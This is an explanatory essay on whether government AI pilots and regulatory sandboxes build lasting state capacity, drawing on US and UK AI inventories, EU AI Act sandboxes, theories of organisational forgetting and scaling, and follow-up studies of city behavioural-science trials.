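# Do government AI pilots build lasting state capacity?

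## Pilots, sandboxes and state capacity

A pilot is a small, temporary trial of a tool, service or rule that a government runs before deciding whether to adopt it permanently. Governments now run many pilots with artificial intelligence (AI), and regulators run a related kind of trial, the regulatory sandbox, for firms that build AI products. These trials are meant partly to show whether something works and partly to teach the government how to do it routinely, without special arrangements. The second aim is less certain to be met, because a trial's money, staff and attention from senior officials may disappear when it ends.

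The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) offers a typical case. In October 2024 it reported on three trials of generative AI, including one in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a large language model to help draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will limit the damage from disasters. DHS called all three trials a success, FedScoop reported, but the next steps differed. The immigration service promised to keep assessing AI in officer training, the department's investigators promised further tests of open-source models, and FEMA still seemed to be at a preliminary stage. In January 2025 DHS published a playbook for other public bodies with examples from its own work (DHS, 2025).

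The pilots left a written record. It is harder to tell whether FEMA kept the people who ran its trial, whether planners changed how they draft plans, whether anyone maintained the software, or whether most of the know-how stayed with a supplier. The same doubts apply to governments that are relying partly on trials to build the technical skill to oversee AI before more capable systems arrive.

### What the trials are officially for

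In March 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) released guidance on moving from small AI experiments to full use. DTA's *AI transition stages and dimensions* illustrates the guidance's three stages with a hypothetical tool that summarises long policy documents. In the proof of concept, an agency builds the tool and tests it on old case files to see whether AI can do the job at all. In the pilot, a small group of policy officers in one division uses it on real documents, with sensitive parts removed, and comments on its accuracy and usability. In production, the whole agency uses it, with IT support and under the normal rules.

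The official purpose changes between the proof of concept and the pilot. A proof of concept tests feasibility and can be discarded afterwards, and the DTA expects some to fail. A pilot ends in a decision about whether to scale. The DTA's list of measures for a pilot covers user satisfaction, feedback and the effect on business operations, but omits what staff can do afterwards that they could not do before.

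US agencies define a pilot in much the same way, as a test in a limited operational setting, according to DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to list their AI uses every year. It also requires testing, monitoring and an appeal process for "high-impact" uses, those that can serve as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Pilots that stay small and short are exempt. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence-plate capture tool back to "pilot" in July 2026, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE gave no reason, and it removed the entries on risk management. The "pilot" label can therefore reflect which rules apply to a tool as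 much as whether the agency is really testing it.

In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, a firm tests its own product and a government body supervises. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, traces the idea to British regulation of financial technology in 2016. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox for AI. The amended text of the Act's *Chapter VI* sets the deadline at 2 August 2027, a year later than the original date. The firm and the authority agree a plan, and the firm then develops or tests its system for a limited time, sometimes in real-world conditions. The authority gives guidance and can suspend the test if it finds risks that cannot be mitigated. A firm that keeps to the plan and follows the guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, though it remains liable for damage to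 others. At the end the authority writes an exit report, which the firm can use to help show that its product complies.

The Act gives sandboxes five objectives: legal certainty, the sharing of best practice, innovation, "evidence-based regulatory learning", and faster access to the market. A sandbox could do well on most of these and teach the regulator very little. The categories also overlap. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the German regulator's page on the subject, includes a pilot project that simulated a sandbox, in effect a trial of how to run trials. (Software engineers use "sandbox" for an isolated computing environment, and the DTA does so too. That is a technical set-up and carries no legal status.)

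### Where capacity sits

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, recommends small pilots in low-risk work because they let agencies "build institutional muscle". A pilot can strengthen one part of an organisation and leave the rest unchanged, so it helps to distinguish five places where capacity can exist.

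Skilled staff are the most obvious part of state capacity and the easiest to lose. In Britain, about half of the roles in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts, which examines public spending. In the United States, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that at least a quarter of the federal job listings that asked for AI skills dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people hired through these listings were still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the government cut its workforce in early 2025, but nobody knows how many of them left.

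Routines are the things an organisation does without anyone having to decide on them each time. Lewis gives the example of the Office of Personnel Management, which could buy an AI tool to extract data from scanned retirement files and still gain almost nothing, because staff would have to fetch the paper originals by hand from underground storage in Pennsylvania.

A third kind of capacity is in tools and data, which means code, usable records, and the systems that hold them. The British committee found that 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk legacy systems still had no funding for repairs.

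Regular use also needs lasting funding and legal powers, while a pilot can run on a one-off grant or an exemption. New York City had spent $100 million on MyCity, an overhaul of its online services, when the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* judged the project poorly managed. The responsible office wanted another $81 million in the 2026 budget to maintain and extend it. US federal agencies start their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so a successful pilot may wait a long time for a permanent budget line.

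The last place is an organisation's working relations with other bodies and with firms. These can help a regulator know whom to call at a developer, but they can also leave the knowledge with the contractor. MyCity drew criticism for its reliance on outside contractors, and its chatbot for business owners ran on Microsoft's cloud platform. In The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), a co-founder of Nuvalence describes the firm's partnership with the city on the tool.

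### Persisting, scaling, evaporating

Lessons from a pilot can persist, scale or evaporate. They persist if the same organisation still uses or knows them years after the pilot ends. They scale if people beyond the original team or site take them up. They evaporate if nobody uses them or remembers how the work was done. A single project can have more than one of these outcomes, because the outcome can differ across the five places. Lessons can also scale without persisting, since other offices may adopt a method that its inventors have dropped.

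Redbox, a chatbot that a British government team built for civil servants, closed as a service, but its code and team survived, so an evaluation of the tool alone would count it as a failure. The reverse, where a tool spreads without building much expertise in government, is probably more common. In early 2026 an OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest US agencies had each given a major commercial chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. These chatbots are widely available, but the knowledge of how they work remains with the companies that sell them.

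Brookings found a similar pattern in the federal list of AI uses. Projects not yet in use were about equally likely to be developed in-house or by contractors, but contractors were involved in 72% of those in full use. Agencies may be able to build prototypes but need suppliers to turn them into working services. Brookings also leaves open the possibility that newer projects rely more on internal staff because agencies have become more capable. The data can't show which explanation is right, partly because only about 1,600 entries, fewer than half of the total, give any details of development.

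New York shows how hard it can be to tell whether a pilot built lasting capacity. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut down the city's business chatbot, which the site's 2024 tests had found giving businesses illegal advice. In July the city announced five in-house teams of technologists to work alongside its agencies (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"*, 2026). If the city learned anything from the chatbot about buying and checking AI, that knowledge may now be in teams like these, and a record of closed services would not show it.

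### Using AI and overseeing it

Pilots may build two different abilities. One is skill in using AI for the government's own work. The other is oversight capacity, the part of state capacity needed to test, understand and regulate AI systems, most of which private firms make.

AI tools have summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the British probation service, according to the Government Digital Service's review *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026). An organisation that uses such tools learns how to buy them, train staff on them and judge whether a summary is good enough for a case file. It does not need to find out what the underlying model could do if misused by hostile actors, or to get test results from a developer who would rather withhold them. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, a conceptual paper without new data, Xavier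 (2026) similarly argues that adoption depends on routines, data arrangements and accountability inside the organisation, while governing the most capable models also requires continuous monitoring of what they can do, a ranking of risks, and triggers that tighten controls when a model crosses a threshold.

Some evidence suggests that agencies do not learn to examine AI carefully just by using it. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses that US agencies had in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required risk information, even though these agencies had plenty of practice using AI. This does not prove that the agencies skipped the work, since they may have tested tools without publishing the results.

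Sandboxes come closer to oversight because officials judge someone else's product, but they do not automatically build that skill. *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025), a proposal for shared testing software, aims to address fragmented assessment methods, a lack of common test standards, and weak feedback between developers and regulators. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) finds that the AI Act does not clearly define a technical basis for passing lessons from sandboxes to the bodies that make the rules.

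Both abilities depend on the same scarce technical people. An engineer who has built AI tools for a ministry is better placed than most officials to question a supplier, and some governments have put such people into testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. A pilot that uses AI can therefore improve a government's oversight of AI, provided its technical staff stay in government and someone assigns them to that work.

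### What good evidence would need

Most of what governments publish about pilots covers whether the tool worked. To show whether pilots build lasting capacity, a study would have to pass four tests.

An assessment of whether pilots build lasting capacity would start by counting all of them, including those nobody announced. In November 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions held up two AI tools as examples of what the technology could do for its staff. It later dropped both, along with several other prototypes, The Independent reported. A list drawn from press releases would have included the two tools but not their cancellation. The important measure is the adoption rate, the share of all trials, successful or not, whose results entered regular practice.

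The US federal inventory is the nearest thing to such a count. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tabulates 3,611 uses from the 2025 data, with 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 in operation, 314 retired and 338 with no stage given. The retired share, about 9%, is not a failure rate for pilots, because tools can also be retired after years of use. In July 2026 DHS retired a tool, in use since 2019, that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. It also deleted the entry for another tool without explanation. Many entries have no stable identifier, so Brookings had to match the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name. It could pair only a little over 1,000 of roughly 2,100 entries from 2024, and what happened to the other half is largely untraceable.

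A follow-up should come at least two years after a pilot ends, because in the first months the original team is usually still there and still enthusiastic. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme that brings in technologists from industry, appoints them for two years, so a check at twelve months would count all of them as capacity gained. The British review of the Exemplars, a set of AI projects backed by the Prime Minister, appeared ten months into the programme. By then GDS could report that departments pilot well and that scaling is slow, and the government had already closed some internal AI pilots, but it was too early to know what would last.

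A study without a comparison group would overstate the effect of pilots by counting changes that would have happened anyway. US agencies reported nearly 70% more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024, with or without pilots. Some of that increase was only a change in reporting, which mainly explains NASA's rise from 18 uses to 425. Positive selection, the choice of sites that are better placed than average, also inflates the estimated effect. Large agencies account for 76% of all reported uses, and an agency with spare engineers is more likely both to run a pilot and to keep what it learned.

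Finally, the study would have to measure capacity itself. GDS's *AI coding assistant trial* describes a cross-government trial, with 2,500 licences between November 2024 and February 2025, that collected usage data, surveys and satisfaction scores. Those are sensible measures for deciding whether to buy the product. To measure capacity, the study would need to assess whether the organisation can change or replace a tool without its supplier, and whether the people who learned to run it are still in post. For a regulator, it would need to assess whether staff can test a product they have never seen, two years after the sandbox closed, without the consultants who designed the first test.

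## Theories of why organisations keep or lose what a trial taught them

Researchers in several fields have tried to explain why a successful trial can have little lasting effect. Organisational scholars study how know-how fades, and economists study why effects shrink as a programme grows. International development specialists have studied public bodies that look capable but cannot do the work, and policy researchers have asked what ministers wanted from a trial. Each account implies a different remedy, so it matters which fits AI pilots best.

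### Know-how that fades

Levitt and March (1988), in their research review *Organizational Learning*, describe organisations as learning by turning past experience into routines, in which they include technologies and shared beliefs as well as procedures. A routine can outlast the people who devised it. A new official can follow a ministry's checklist for testing a supplier's chatbot without knowing which failure led a colleague to write it.

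An organisation can lose what a trial taught it in several ways. Much experience is never written down because recording it costs too much. Newcomers fail to learn old routines when too many arrive at once, or when the people who should teach them have little time or standing. Staff also struggle to recall procedures that they seldom use or that fall outside their office's regular channels. Most pilots run all of these risks because a small team works outside the normal line of management, with a tool that few of its colleagues have used.

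Levitt and March also describe a "competency trap". People get better at whatever procedure they use most, so an inferior method they know well can outperform a superior one they have barely tried. They then never practise the superior method enough to discover that it is better. A twelve-week trial of an AI tool compares beginners using the tool with experts using the old method. The trap is weaker when the new method is much better, which may be true of some AI tools. But researchers who followed up trials in US cities found that existing routines were hard to displace.

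In 1990 the management scholar Linda Argote and two colleagues put a number on the fading, using records of American shipbuilding in the Second World War. They treated experience as a stock that loses a fixed share of its value each month, a process known as knowledge depreciation. In yearly form:

K(t+1) = (1 − d)K(t) + L

Here K(t) is the organisation's know-how at the start of year t, d is the share it loses in a year, and L is what it learns during year t.

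Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of an AI team's know-how leaves with departing staff each year and 30% of the rest goes out of date as the models change. The share that survives the year is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so d, the share lost, is 0.44. Without new learning, a stock of 100 falls to 56 after one year, 31 after two and about 18 after three. Keeping it at 100 would take 44 units of new learning a year.

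The formula also implies that the size of the original pilot eventually stops mattering, because with steady learning the stock settles at L divided by d. In the example, an agency that learns 10 units a year ends up with about 23, whether it learned 50 units or 500 from its pilot. It can raise that level by learning more each year or by losing less. Halving the staff losses to 10% would leave 25 of the original 100 units after three years without new learning, and halving the rate at which methods go out of date would leave 31.

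The size of d in practice is disputed. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the labour used to build each of the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed produced between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the hours needed had fallen to about a sixth of those for the first. They then rose again, although Lockheed kept building. An ordinary learning curve, which treats experience from every plane as permanent, fitted the first 112 planes well and the rest badly. A model that allowed experience to depreciate fitted both periods. Benkard estimated that 96% of the stock of experience survived each month, or 61% over a year.

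Lockheed barely changed its production process in those years, so little of this loss came from methods going out of date. Benkard attributes much of it to layoffs and to a union agreement that let senior workers move into better jobs as they opened up, so that one vacancy could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. Know-how was also very specific. When Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, only about 70% of the production tasks carried over, even though workers built both versions in the same plants. If software is similar, an agency that replaces its chatbot with another supplier's will lose some of what it learned from the first one even if nobody leaves.

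Later work cast doubt on the size of these losses. In *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Clement (2011) describes a new analysis of the same Lockheed planes by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at a rival manufacturer. When they added strikes and parts shortages to the model, forgetting played a much smaller role, though they had to use a stand-in for Lockheed's shortages. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used archival records of the wartime shipyards and concluded that the rate of forgetting there "may well be zero".

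The 61% figure probably underestimates the survival rate for a factory that keeps running, but it may not for a pilot. Kleiner and colleagues argue that strikes did little harm because managers stayed and worked on the production line, whereas the end of a pilot often removes the manager along with the team. There is also some evidence from services, which are closer to what governments do. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) found that staff turnover in ambulance companies caused twice as much forgetting as the decay of individual skills.

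*Institutional Amnesia* (Pollitt, 2000) is the main source on government itself, and it argues from examples. Pollitt attributes the loss of institutional memory to constant reorganisation, changes in how offices store records, the decline of the lifelong public service career, and management fashions that treat the past as irrelevant. One example is OFTEL, then Britain's telecoms regulator, where staff turnover was so high that its consultants were sometimes the best substitute for an institutional memory. In another, a senior European Commission official explained that the archives held plenty of past evaluations, but staff had no time to read them and some did not know they existed.

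Pollitt (2000) expects memory to be weakest in task forces and project teams, which work under pressure and keep poor records, but acknowledges that nobody had measured how widespread the problem was. Governments rely on such teams for much of their innovation, and these teams typically run AI pilots. In *Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?*, Pollitt (2009) hypothesises more broadly that newer and looser forms of organisation remember less well than traditional bureaucracies.

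If this account is right, know-how from an AI pilot starts to fade when practice stops, even if the trial succeeded. It lasts longer where the work becomes part of somebody's permanent job.

### Effects that shrink with scale

The economists Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List, with several colleagues, ask why a programme that worked in a trial often works less well when a government extends it. They argue that even if nobody forgets anything, the trial result may have been a fluke, the people and places in the trial may have been unusual, or the programme may cost more or work differently once it is large.

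Flukes are more common than they seem, because most new ideas fail. Let p be the share of tested ideas that really work, s the chance that a trial detects one that works, and a the chance that a useless idea passes anyway. The share of successful trials that reflect a real effect is then

sp / (sp + a(1 − p))

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one tool in ten works, and that trials detect 80% of those and wrongly pass 5% of the others. Then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64% of the tools that pass actually work, and if a government scaled all of them, more than a third would fail. If the trials instead rely on user satisfaction surveys, as many AI pilots do, and wrongly pass 20% of the tools that don't work, the share falls to 31%.

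The second problem is positive selection, the choice of trial sites that are more likely than others to succeed. China's government has done this in many of its policy experiments. In England, the Whole System Demonstrators tested devices that monitor patients at home, and two of the three sites already had experience with them. The programme was also meant to join up health care and social care. *Policy pilots as public sector projects* (Ettelt and Mays, 2019) reports that it found too few people who needed both and whom a device could help, so there was little to join up. A careful trial would not have prevented this. Ettelt and Mays point out that the designs that best establish cause and effect, such as randomised trials, are often hard to generalise from and rarely give managers elsewhere the practical detail they need.

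Another theory concerns the cost of expanding a pilot. A pilot can take the ten most willing caseworkers and have the supplier's engineers on call, while a national service has to use whoever is in post. AI has an advantage here because another copy of a program costs little, whereas another good teacher or nurse costs a full salary. But the work around the software, such as training staff, checking its output and connecting it to old databases, is still expensive to expand. Economists would therefore expect AI tools to spread more easily than most public programmes, but the gains from them to shrink wherever they depend on that work.

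This theory is about effects on the public or on productivity, and it explains little about what officials know. A department might scale up a tool, find the benefit halved, and still have gained a team that can run such tools.

### Bodies that copy the form of capable ones

Many governments in poor countries have adopted the laws, agencies and procedures of rich countries, often with foreign advice and money, and still cannot deliver services. The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this isomorphic mimicry, a term they borrow from biology and the sociology of organisations. An agency that looks capable gets approval and funding even when it cannot do its job, so it is under less pressure to become capable.

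Levitt and March summarise earlier sociological research in which organisations copy one another's practices to show that they share accepted goals, and gain public support by doing so. One study they cite examined American cities' adoption of civil service reform. The fit between the reform and a city's circumstances explained a good deal of the early adoption. Later adopters seem mostly to have been imitating other cities.

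The same pattern may appear in the sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires, since a government could set one up with little more than a legal notice, a website and an application form. If Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock are right, some of these sandboxes will exist on paper but admit few firms and teach their regulators little. Official reports from those that do run would look similar whether or not the staff could examine an AI system themselves.

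The remedy these three propose is the best theoretical case for pilots. Officials should start from a problem that they themselves recognise, instead of from a solution that worked elsewhere. They need permission from their superiors to depart from normal practice. They then try something small, look at the result, change it and try again, and others learn from the people who did the work. Capability in this view comes from repeated practice at solving problems, in the way that a muscle comes from exercise. (Lewis's case for small pilots rests on the same idea.)

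A department learns something about the tool from a typical pilot, but it gets only one round of practice, and the supplier often does much of that practice. On this theory, a team that has taken one benefits form through six versions would have more lasting ability than a team that ran six unrelated trials.

Levitt and March argue that when an organisation makes frequent small changes, each one alters the situation before anyone has understood the effect of the last, and the result can be random drift that feels like learning. They recommend patience. The strength of this objection depends partly on how soon feedback arrives. A team that checks AI-written case summaries against the originals can see within days whether a change helped, so quick repetition should teach it a lot. A regulator that wants to know whether its guidance prevented harm may wait years for an answer, so I expect the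 objection to be stronger for that kind of work.

### Trials that had other purposes

All of these accounts assume that a government runs a trial mainly to learn. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences*, tested that assumption on three English programmes in health and social care. They interviewed 31 officials, evaluators and local managers and read more than 50 policy documents. They found that pilots served four purposes: to test whether a policy works, to begin carrying it out, to show others how to do it, and to learn how to put it into practice. Every programme had more than one purpose, and these purposes conflicted.

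The clearest case is Individual Budgets, which began in 2006 and gave people money to buy their own social care in place of the council's services. Thirteen councils took part in a randomised trial. Less than a year in, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that the budgets would soon become national policy. The councils now had to prepare for the national scheme while explaining to people in the control group why they could not yet have a budget.

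The Whole System Demonstrators had a similar conflict from the start. A randomised trial with more than 6,000 participants was meant to test whether the devices worked, while a network funded by the same department encouraged the health service to invest in them. Interviewees told Ettelt and colleagues that winning over sceptical professionals was a main reason for making the trial so large. *Policy experiments*, by Ettelt et al., likewise describes randomised trials that were expected to confirm the direction of policy. When the results showed moderate benefits from the individual technologies, the government stressed the good news to justify more spending.

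Pilots can also let governments put off a decision. English governments have run one programme after another to join up health and social care. Ettelt and Mays note that ministers could have put the two systems under one law with a single budget, but regarded that as too difficult. A pilot shows that the government is doing something, leaves the existing arrangements alone, and passes much of the blame for any failure to local managers. It also limits opposition, because critics find it harder to attack something that is officially only a test. Ettelt and Mays are unsure how cynical to be about this, and say they disagree with each other.

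It is hard to know how far these cases generalise. Ettelt and colleagues chose programmes with unusually thorough independent evaluations, so politics may play an even larger part in pilots that nobody evaluates. But these were large, expensive reforms that ministers cared about, and a trial of AI note-taking in one office will attract less attention. AI pilots that a head of government has publicly endorsed look more like the English cases.

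A minister, a hospital manager and an evaluator could each judge such a pilot differently. Checkland et al. (2021) argue that a pilot's success includes political success, meaning whether it improves a government's reputation or advances its ideas. They tried out their approach on the Vanguard programme, which tested new ways of organising care in the English health service for three years from 2015. The programme received £329 million, with £60 million spent on support and evaluation, according to ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand.

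Political motives can also preserve what a pilot built. In the Individual Budgets programme, nobody had a working method for calculating how much money each person should get, so the councils had to develop one, with help from health department officials. The minister's announcement damaged the experiment, but it also meant the councils would need the method permanently. If the experiment had been run honestly and the result had been disappointing, they would have had no reason to keep it. On this theory, know-how survives where the policy keeps its political backing, and it can vanish within weeks when a new minister has other priorities, even if the trial went well.

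### Findings that would separate the theories

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same pilot. A new minister may cut its budget, causing the team to leave and the know-how to fade as the depreciation formula describes. Later evidence can distinguish between the accounts because they differ on where the loss appears, when it happens and what would have prevented it.

The simplest way to test these theories is to check the original site again long after the trial. If an AI tool still saves caseworkers time there but saves little in other offices, that would favour the economists' account, since the know-how has lasted and the problem arose when the tool spread. If the benefit has also faded at the original site, forgetting is more likely, especially where the original staff have left. A decline among staff who stayed and kept using the tool would count against both explanations,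 and might only mean that the supplier had changed the product.

Timing also helps identify why an organisation lost what a trial taught it. Forgetting should be gradual and follow staff departures and disuse, whereas a sudden end soon after an election, a reshuffle or the end of a grant suggests that politics or money was the cause.

Researchers could use adoption records to test whether governments run pilots mainly to learn. If they do, they should adopt tools with strong results far more often than tools with weak ones. A weak link between results and adoption would fit either the political account or inertia. If politics explains it, tools that a minister has announced should be adopted more often, whereas inertia should lead offices to adopt tools that fit into a form, letter or database they already use.

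Imitation is hard to detect from documents, because organisations that only imitate capable ones can still produce good documents. A better test would give a regulator's staff an unfamiliar product to assess, and give the same task to a similar regulator that had never run a sandbox. If the two did equally well, the sandbox would have added little. The theory that repeated problem-solving builds capacity also needs a comparison, between teams that went through many rounds on one problem and teams that spent the same money on a single trial. If the first group were no more capable two years later, the best theoretical argument for pilots would be much weaker.

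## Randomised trials followed up years later

Researchers have gone back to a few sets of trials years after they ended, and their findings help to choose between these theories. The most complete record comes from *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024), which traced 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a letter, email or other message to residents. Two to six years later, the researchers asked whether the city had used the message since.

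The cities ran the trials with BIT North America, the American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Such organisations, known as nudge units, look for small changes in wording or presentation that lead more people to do something useful, such as paying a bill on time. In one trial, a city sent a simplified letter to randomly chosen drivers with overdue traffic fines and the usual letter to the rest, then compared how many in each group paid within three months. Across all 73 trials, the new messages raised the share of people who took the intended action by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

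These trials were among the easiest to act on. City staff designed the messages with BIT, and the city's lawyers and communications team dealt with any objections before the trial began. BIT gave its advice free and presented the results to city leaders afterwards. To keep using a message, a city usually only had to send a letter.

### What the cities kept

BIT's records did not show what happened after the trials, so from March 2021 the researchers contacted all 67 city departments that had taken part. Getting an answer about every trial took a year and an average of four exchanges with each department. The researchers counted a message as adopted if the department had used it at any point after the trial. Departments had adopted a tested message in 20 of the 73 trials (27%). BIT handed over its records of failures as well as successes, so this rate covers both.

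| Trials | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 73 | 27% |
| No effect, or a negative one | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Positive effect that could be chance | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 | 30% |
| City contact still in the same department | 15 of 46 | 33% |
| All city contacts gone | 5 of 27 | 19% |
| City already sent the message before the trial | 14 of 21 | 67% |
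| Message was new | 6 of 52 | 12% |

Cities were nearly as likely to keep a message that had failed as one that had clearly worked. Bad advice doesn't explain this, because BIT based its recommendations mainly on statistical significance. Cities adopted messages with larger effects more often (38% in the top third by effect size, 17% in the bottom third), but with so few trials that could be luck. The gap between departments that had kept a contact from the trial and those that had not could also be luck, since a gap that wide would turn up about one time in eight if keeping a contact made no difference.

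Whether the city had been sending some version of the message before the trial mattered far more. The gap in adoption between existing and new messages was 55 percentage points, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for effect size, city, policy area and staff seniority. Cities dropped almost all the new messages, including two that had raised the outcome by more than 20 points.

Departments rarely adopted new messages, even where someone from the trial was still there. They adopted 4 of 31 in those cases and 2 of 21 where everyone had left. For existing messages, the figures were 11 of 15 and 3 of 6. The numbers are small, but they suggest that routines preserve knowledge more than people do. Forgetting the results does not seem to have been the main problem either. Of the 15 staff contacts who said they remembered a result, 14 had it right, although people with a hazy memory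 were probably less likely to mention it.

The 27% adoption rate is best read as an upper limit on persistence, because a letter that a city sent for one more year and then dropped still counts as adopted. The rate also excludes 27 trials that BIT and a city began but abandoned because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles. Including them brings the total to 100 trials and the adoption rate to 20%.

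### Why existing messages did better

DellaVigna and colleagues consider four explanations for the gap. The simplest is that a city already sending a letter has money for it in the budget. But the gap was about as wide for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, as it was for paper.

State capacity could also explain the gap, since departments that already wrote to residents may have been better run. The gap was just as large between trials within the same city, so differences between cities cannot account for it. Differences between departments are harder to exclude. The researchers used online forms as a rough sign of a department's capacity, and found that departments in the trials posted and updated forms about as often as their counterparts in similar cities nearby. However, in both groups of cities, departments that already sent messages posted more forms, and the researchers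 leave the reason open. These results weaken the capacity explanation but don't rule it out.

Officials might also have had private reasons that no data set would record, such as a belief that one message was more useful than another. The researchers can argue against this explanation only indirectly. Setting up a new message takes more work than changing an old one, so officials who agreed to that work were probably keener from the start, which would have narrowed the gap. The estimated effect also rose slightly when the researchers controlled for more of the factors they could measure. If a hidden cause of the same kind were behind the effect, the estimate should have shrunk.

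The remaining explanation is organisational inertia, which the researchers think is the most likely. They split adoption into deciding whether to send anything and deciding what to write. A city that mails a tax notice every year has already decided to send something, and changing the wording is easy. When a message was created for the trial, nobody has the job of sending it again.

If this is right, cities that dropped a new message should have sent nothing at all instead of going back to some other wording, and that happened in every case. Cities that did send something should also have responded to evidence. In five of the six adopted trials that had tested several new versions, the city chose the most effective one. Among existing messages, cities adopted 9 of the 10 with statistically significant results and 5 of the 11 without. Among new messages, they adopted 1 of 23 with significant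 results and 5 of 29 without. So strong evidence seems to have helped only where the city was going to send a message anyway, though the pattern is less clear for effect size than for statistical significance.

Inertia may not explain every case in which cities dropped a new message, because some messages may no longer have been needed. A police force that sends postcards during a recruitment drive, for example, has no reason to keep sending them once the posts are full. Controlling for policy area only partly accounts for this. The study also can't test whether politics determines which pilots last, because the cities settled political objections before each trial began.

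### What adoption was worth, and what staff wanted

To estimate how much cities lost through inertia, the researchers took the best-performing version in each trial and counted its effect if the city had adopted a message, or zero if it had not. The average was 0.89 percentage points, about a third of the 2.70 points cities would have gained by adopting every message with a positive effect. Cities gained 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points for existing messages, and 0.32 of a possible 2.48 for new ones.

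These figures assume that the effects last, and they are probably too high because the best of several uncertain results is usually partly due to luck. The share captured is more reliable than the levels.

The researchers also asked city employees what would have helped their cities adopt the messages that worked. Seventeen answered for 25 of the 31 trials in which a message had worked but the city had not adopted it, and 45 officials from other cities answered too. Both groups said it would help most if senior decision-makers made adoption a priority. Help with logistics, training, more staff and money for the messages ranked next, and reminders and stronger evidence ranked last. One respondent explained that people had done evaluation on top of their regular jobs, so it got low priority unless a manager expected it. These are staff opinions about what would help, and nobody has tested them.

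Before the results were public, 118 people, including researchers, nudge unit staff and government workers, predicted an adoption rate of 32%, which was close to the actual rate. But they expected existing messages to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points. Government workers predicted 22 points, still less than half the real gap. Officials who plan AI pilots may be just as likely to misjudge which ones will last.

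### Whether cities learned to run trials

BIT North America also wanted city agencies to be able to run randomised trials on their own, an aim that matters more for state capacity. Nobody measured systematically whether they could. DellaVigna and colleagues asked staff about the messages and noted other effects when staff happened to mention them.

They recorded such effects, which they call "broad adoption", in 22% of the trials. The category includes cities that reused an idea elsewhere, such as one that stopped texting people about hearings but began sending similarly worded texts about citations. It also includes cities that went on to experiment for themselves. One city ran three more trials, two set up internal teams (one of which had run at least four trials), and a tax and licensing office took up the method. If these were all different cities, four of the 30 had kept some ability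 to run trials.

The true share could be higher, because staff had to raise the subject themselves. It could also be lower, because the researchers took staff at their word, and a city willing to work with a nudge unit might have started its own trials anyway. The researchers could easily have collected a better measure by asking every city how many trials it had run since its last one with BIT, and asking the same of similar cities that had never worked with BIT.

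Broad adoption followed a different pattern from the adoption of messages. It was more common after statistically significant results and did not depend on whether the message had existed before. DellaVigna and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but the pattern makes sense because a city can apply a good idea to any letter it already sends, even if it drops the letter in which it first tried the idea.

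### Other follow-ups

DellaVigna and colleagues compare their 27% with earlier estimates, including 24% for US-funded development projects, 36% for Brazilian towns, 46% for Indian textile plants and 54% for Chinese policy experiments that went national (Wang and Yang). These estimates measure such different things that their closeness to 27% means little.

The Brazilian figure comes from an experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). At a 2016 national convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter went through the results of trials in other places. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent such reminders.

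In the group without invitations, 31.7% of municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised the chance by 10.3 percentage points, but only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so about 31.7 + (0.379 × 10.3) = 35.6% of the invited group should have sent them. This is evidently the source of the 36%. Most of those municipalities would have sent reminders anyway. Roughly one in ten mayors who heard the evidence acted because of it, which is a better measure of its effect, though the margin of error on that estimate just reaches zero.

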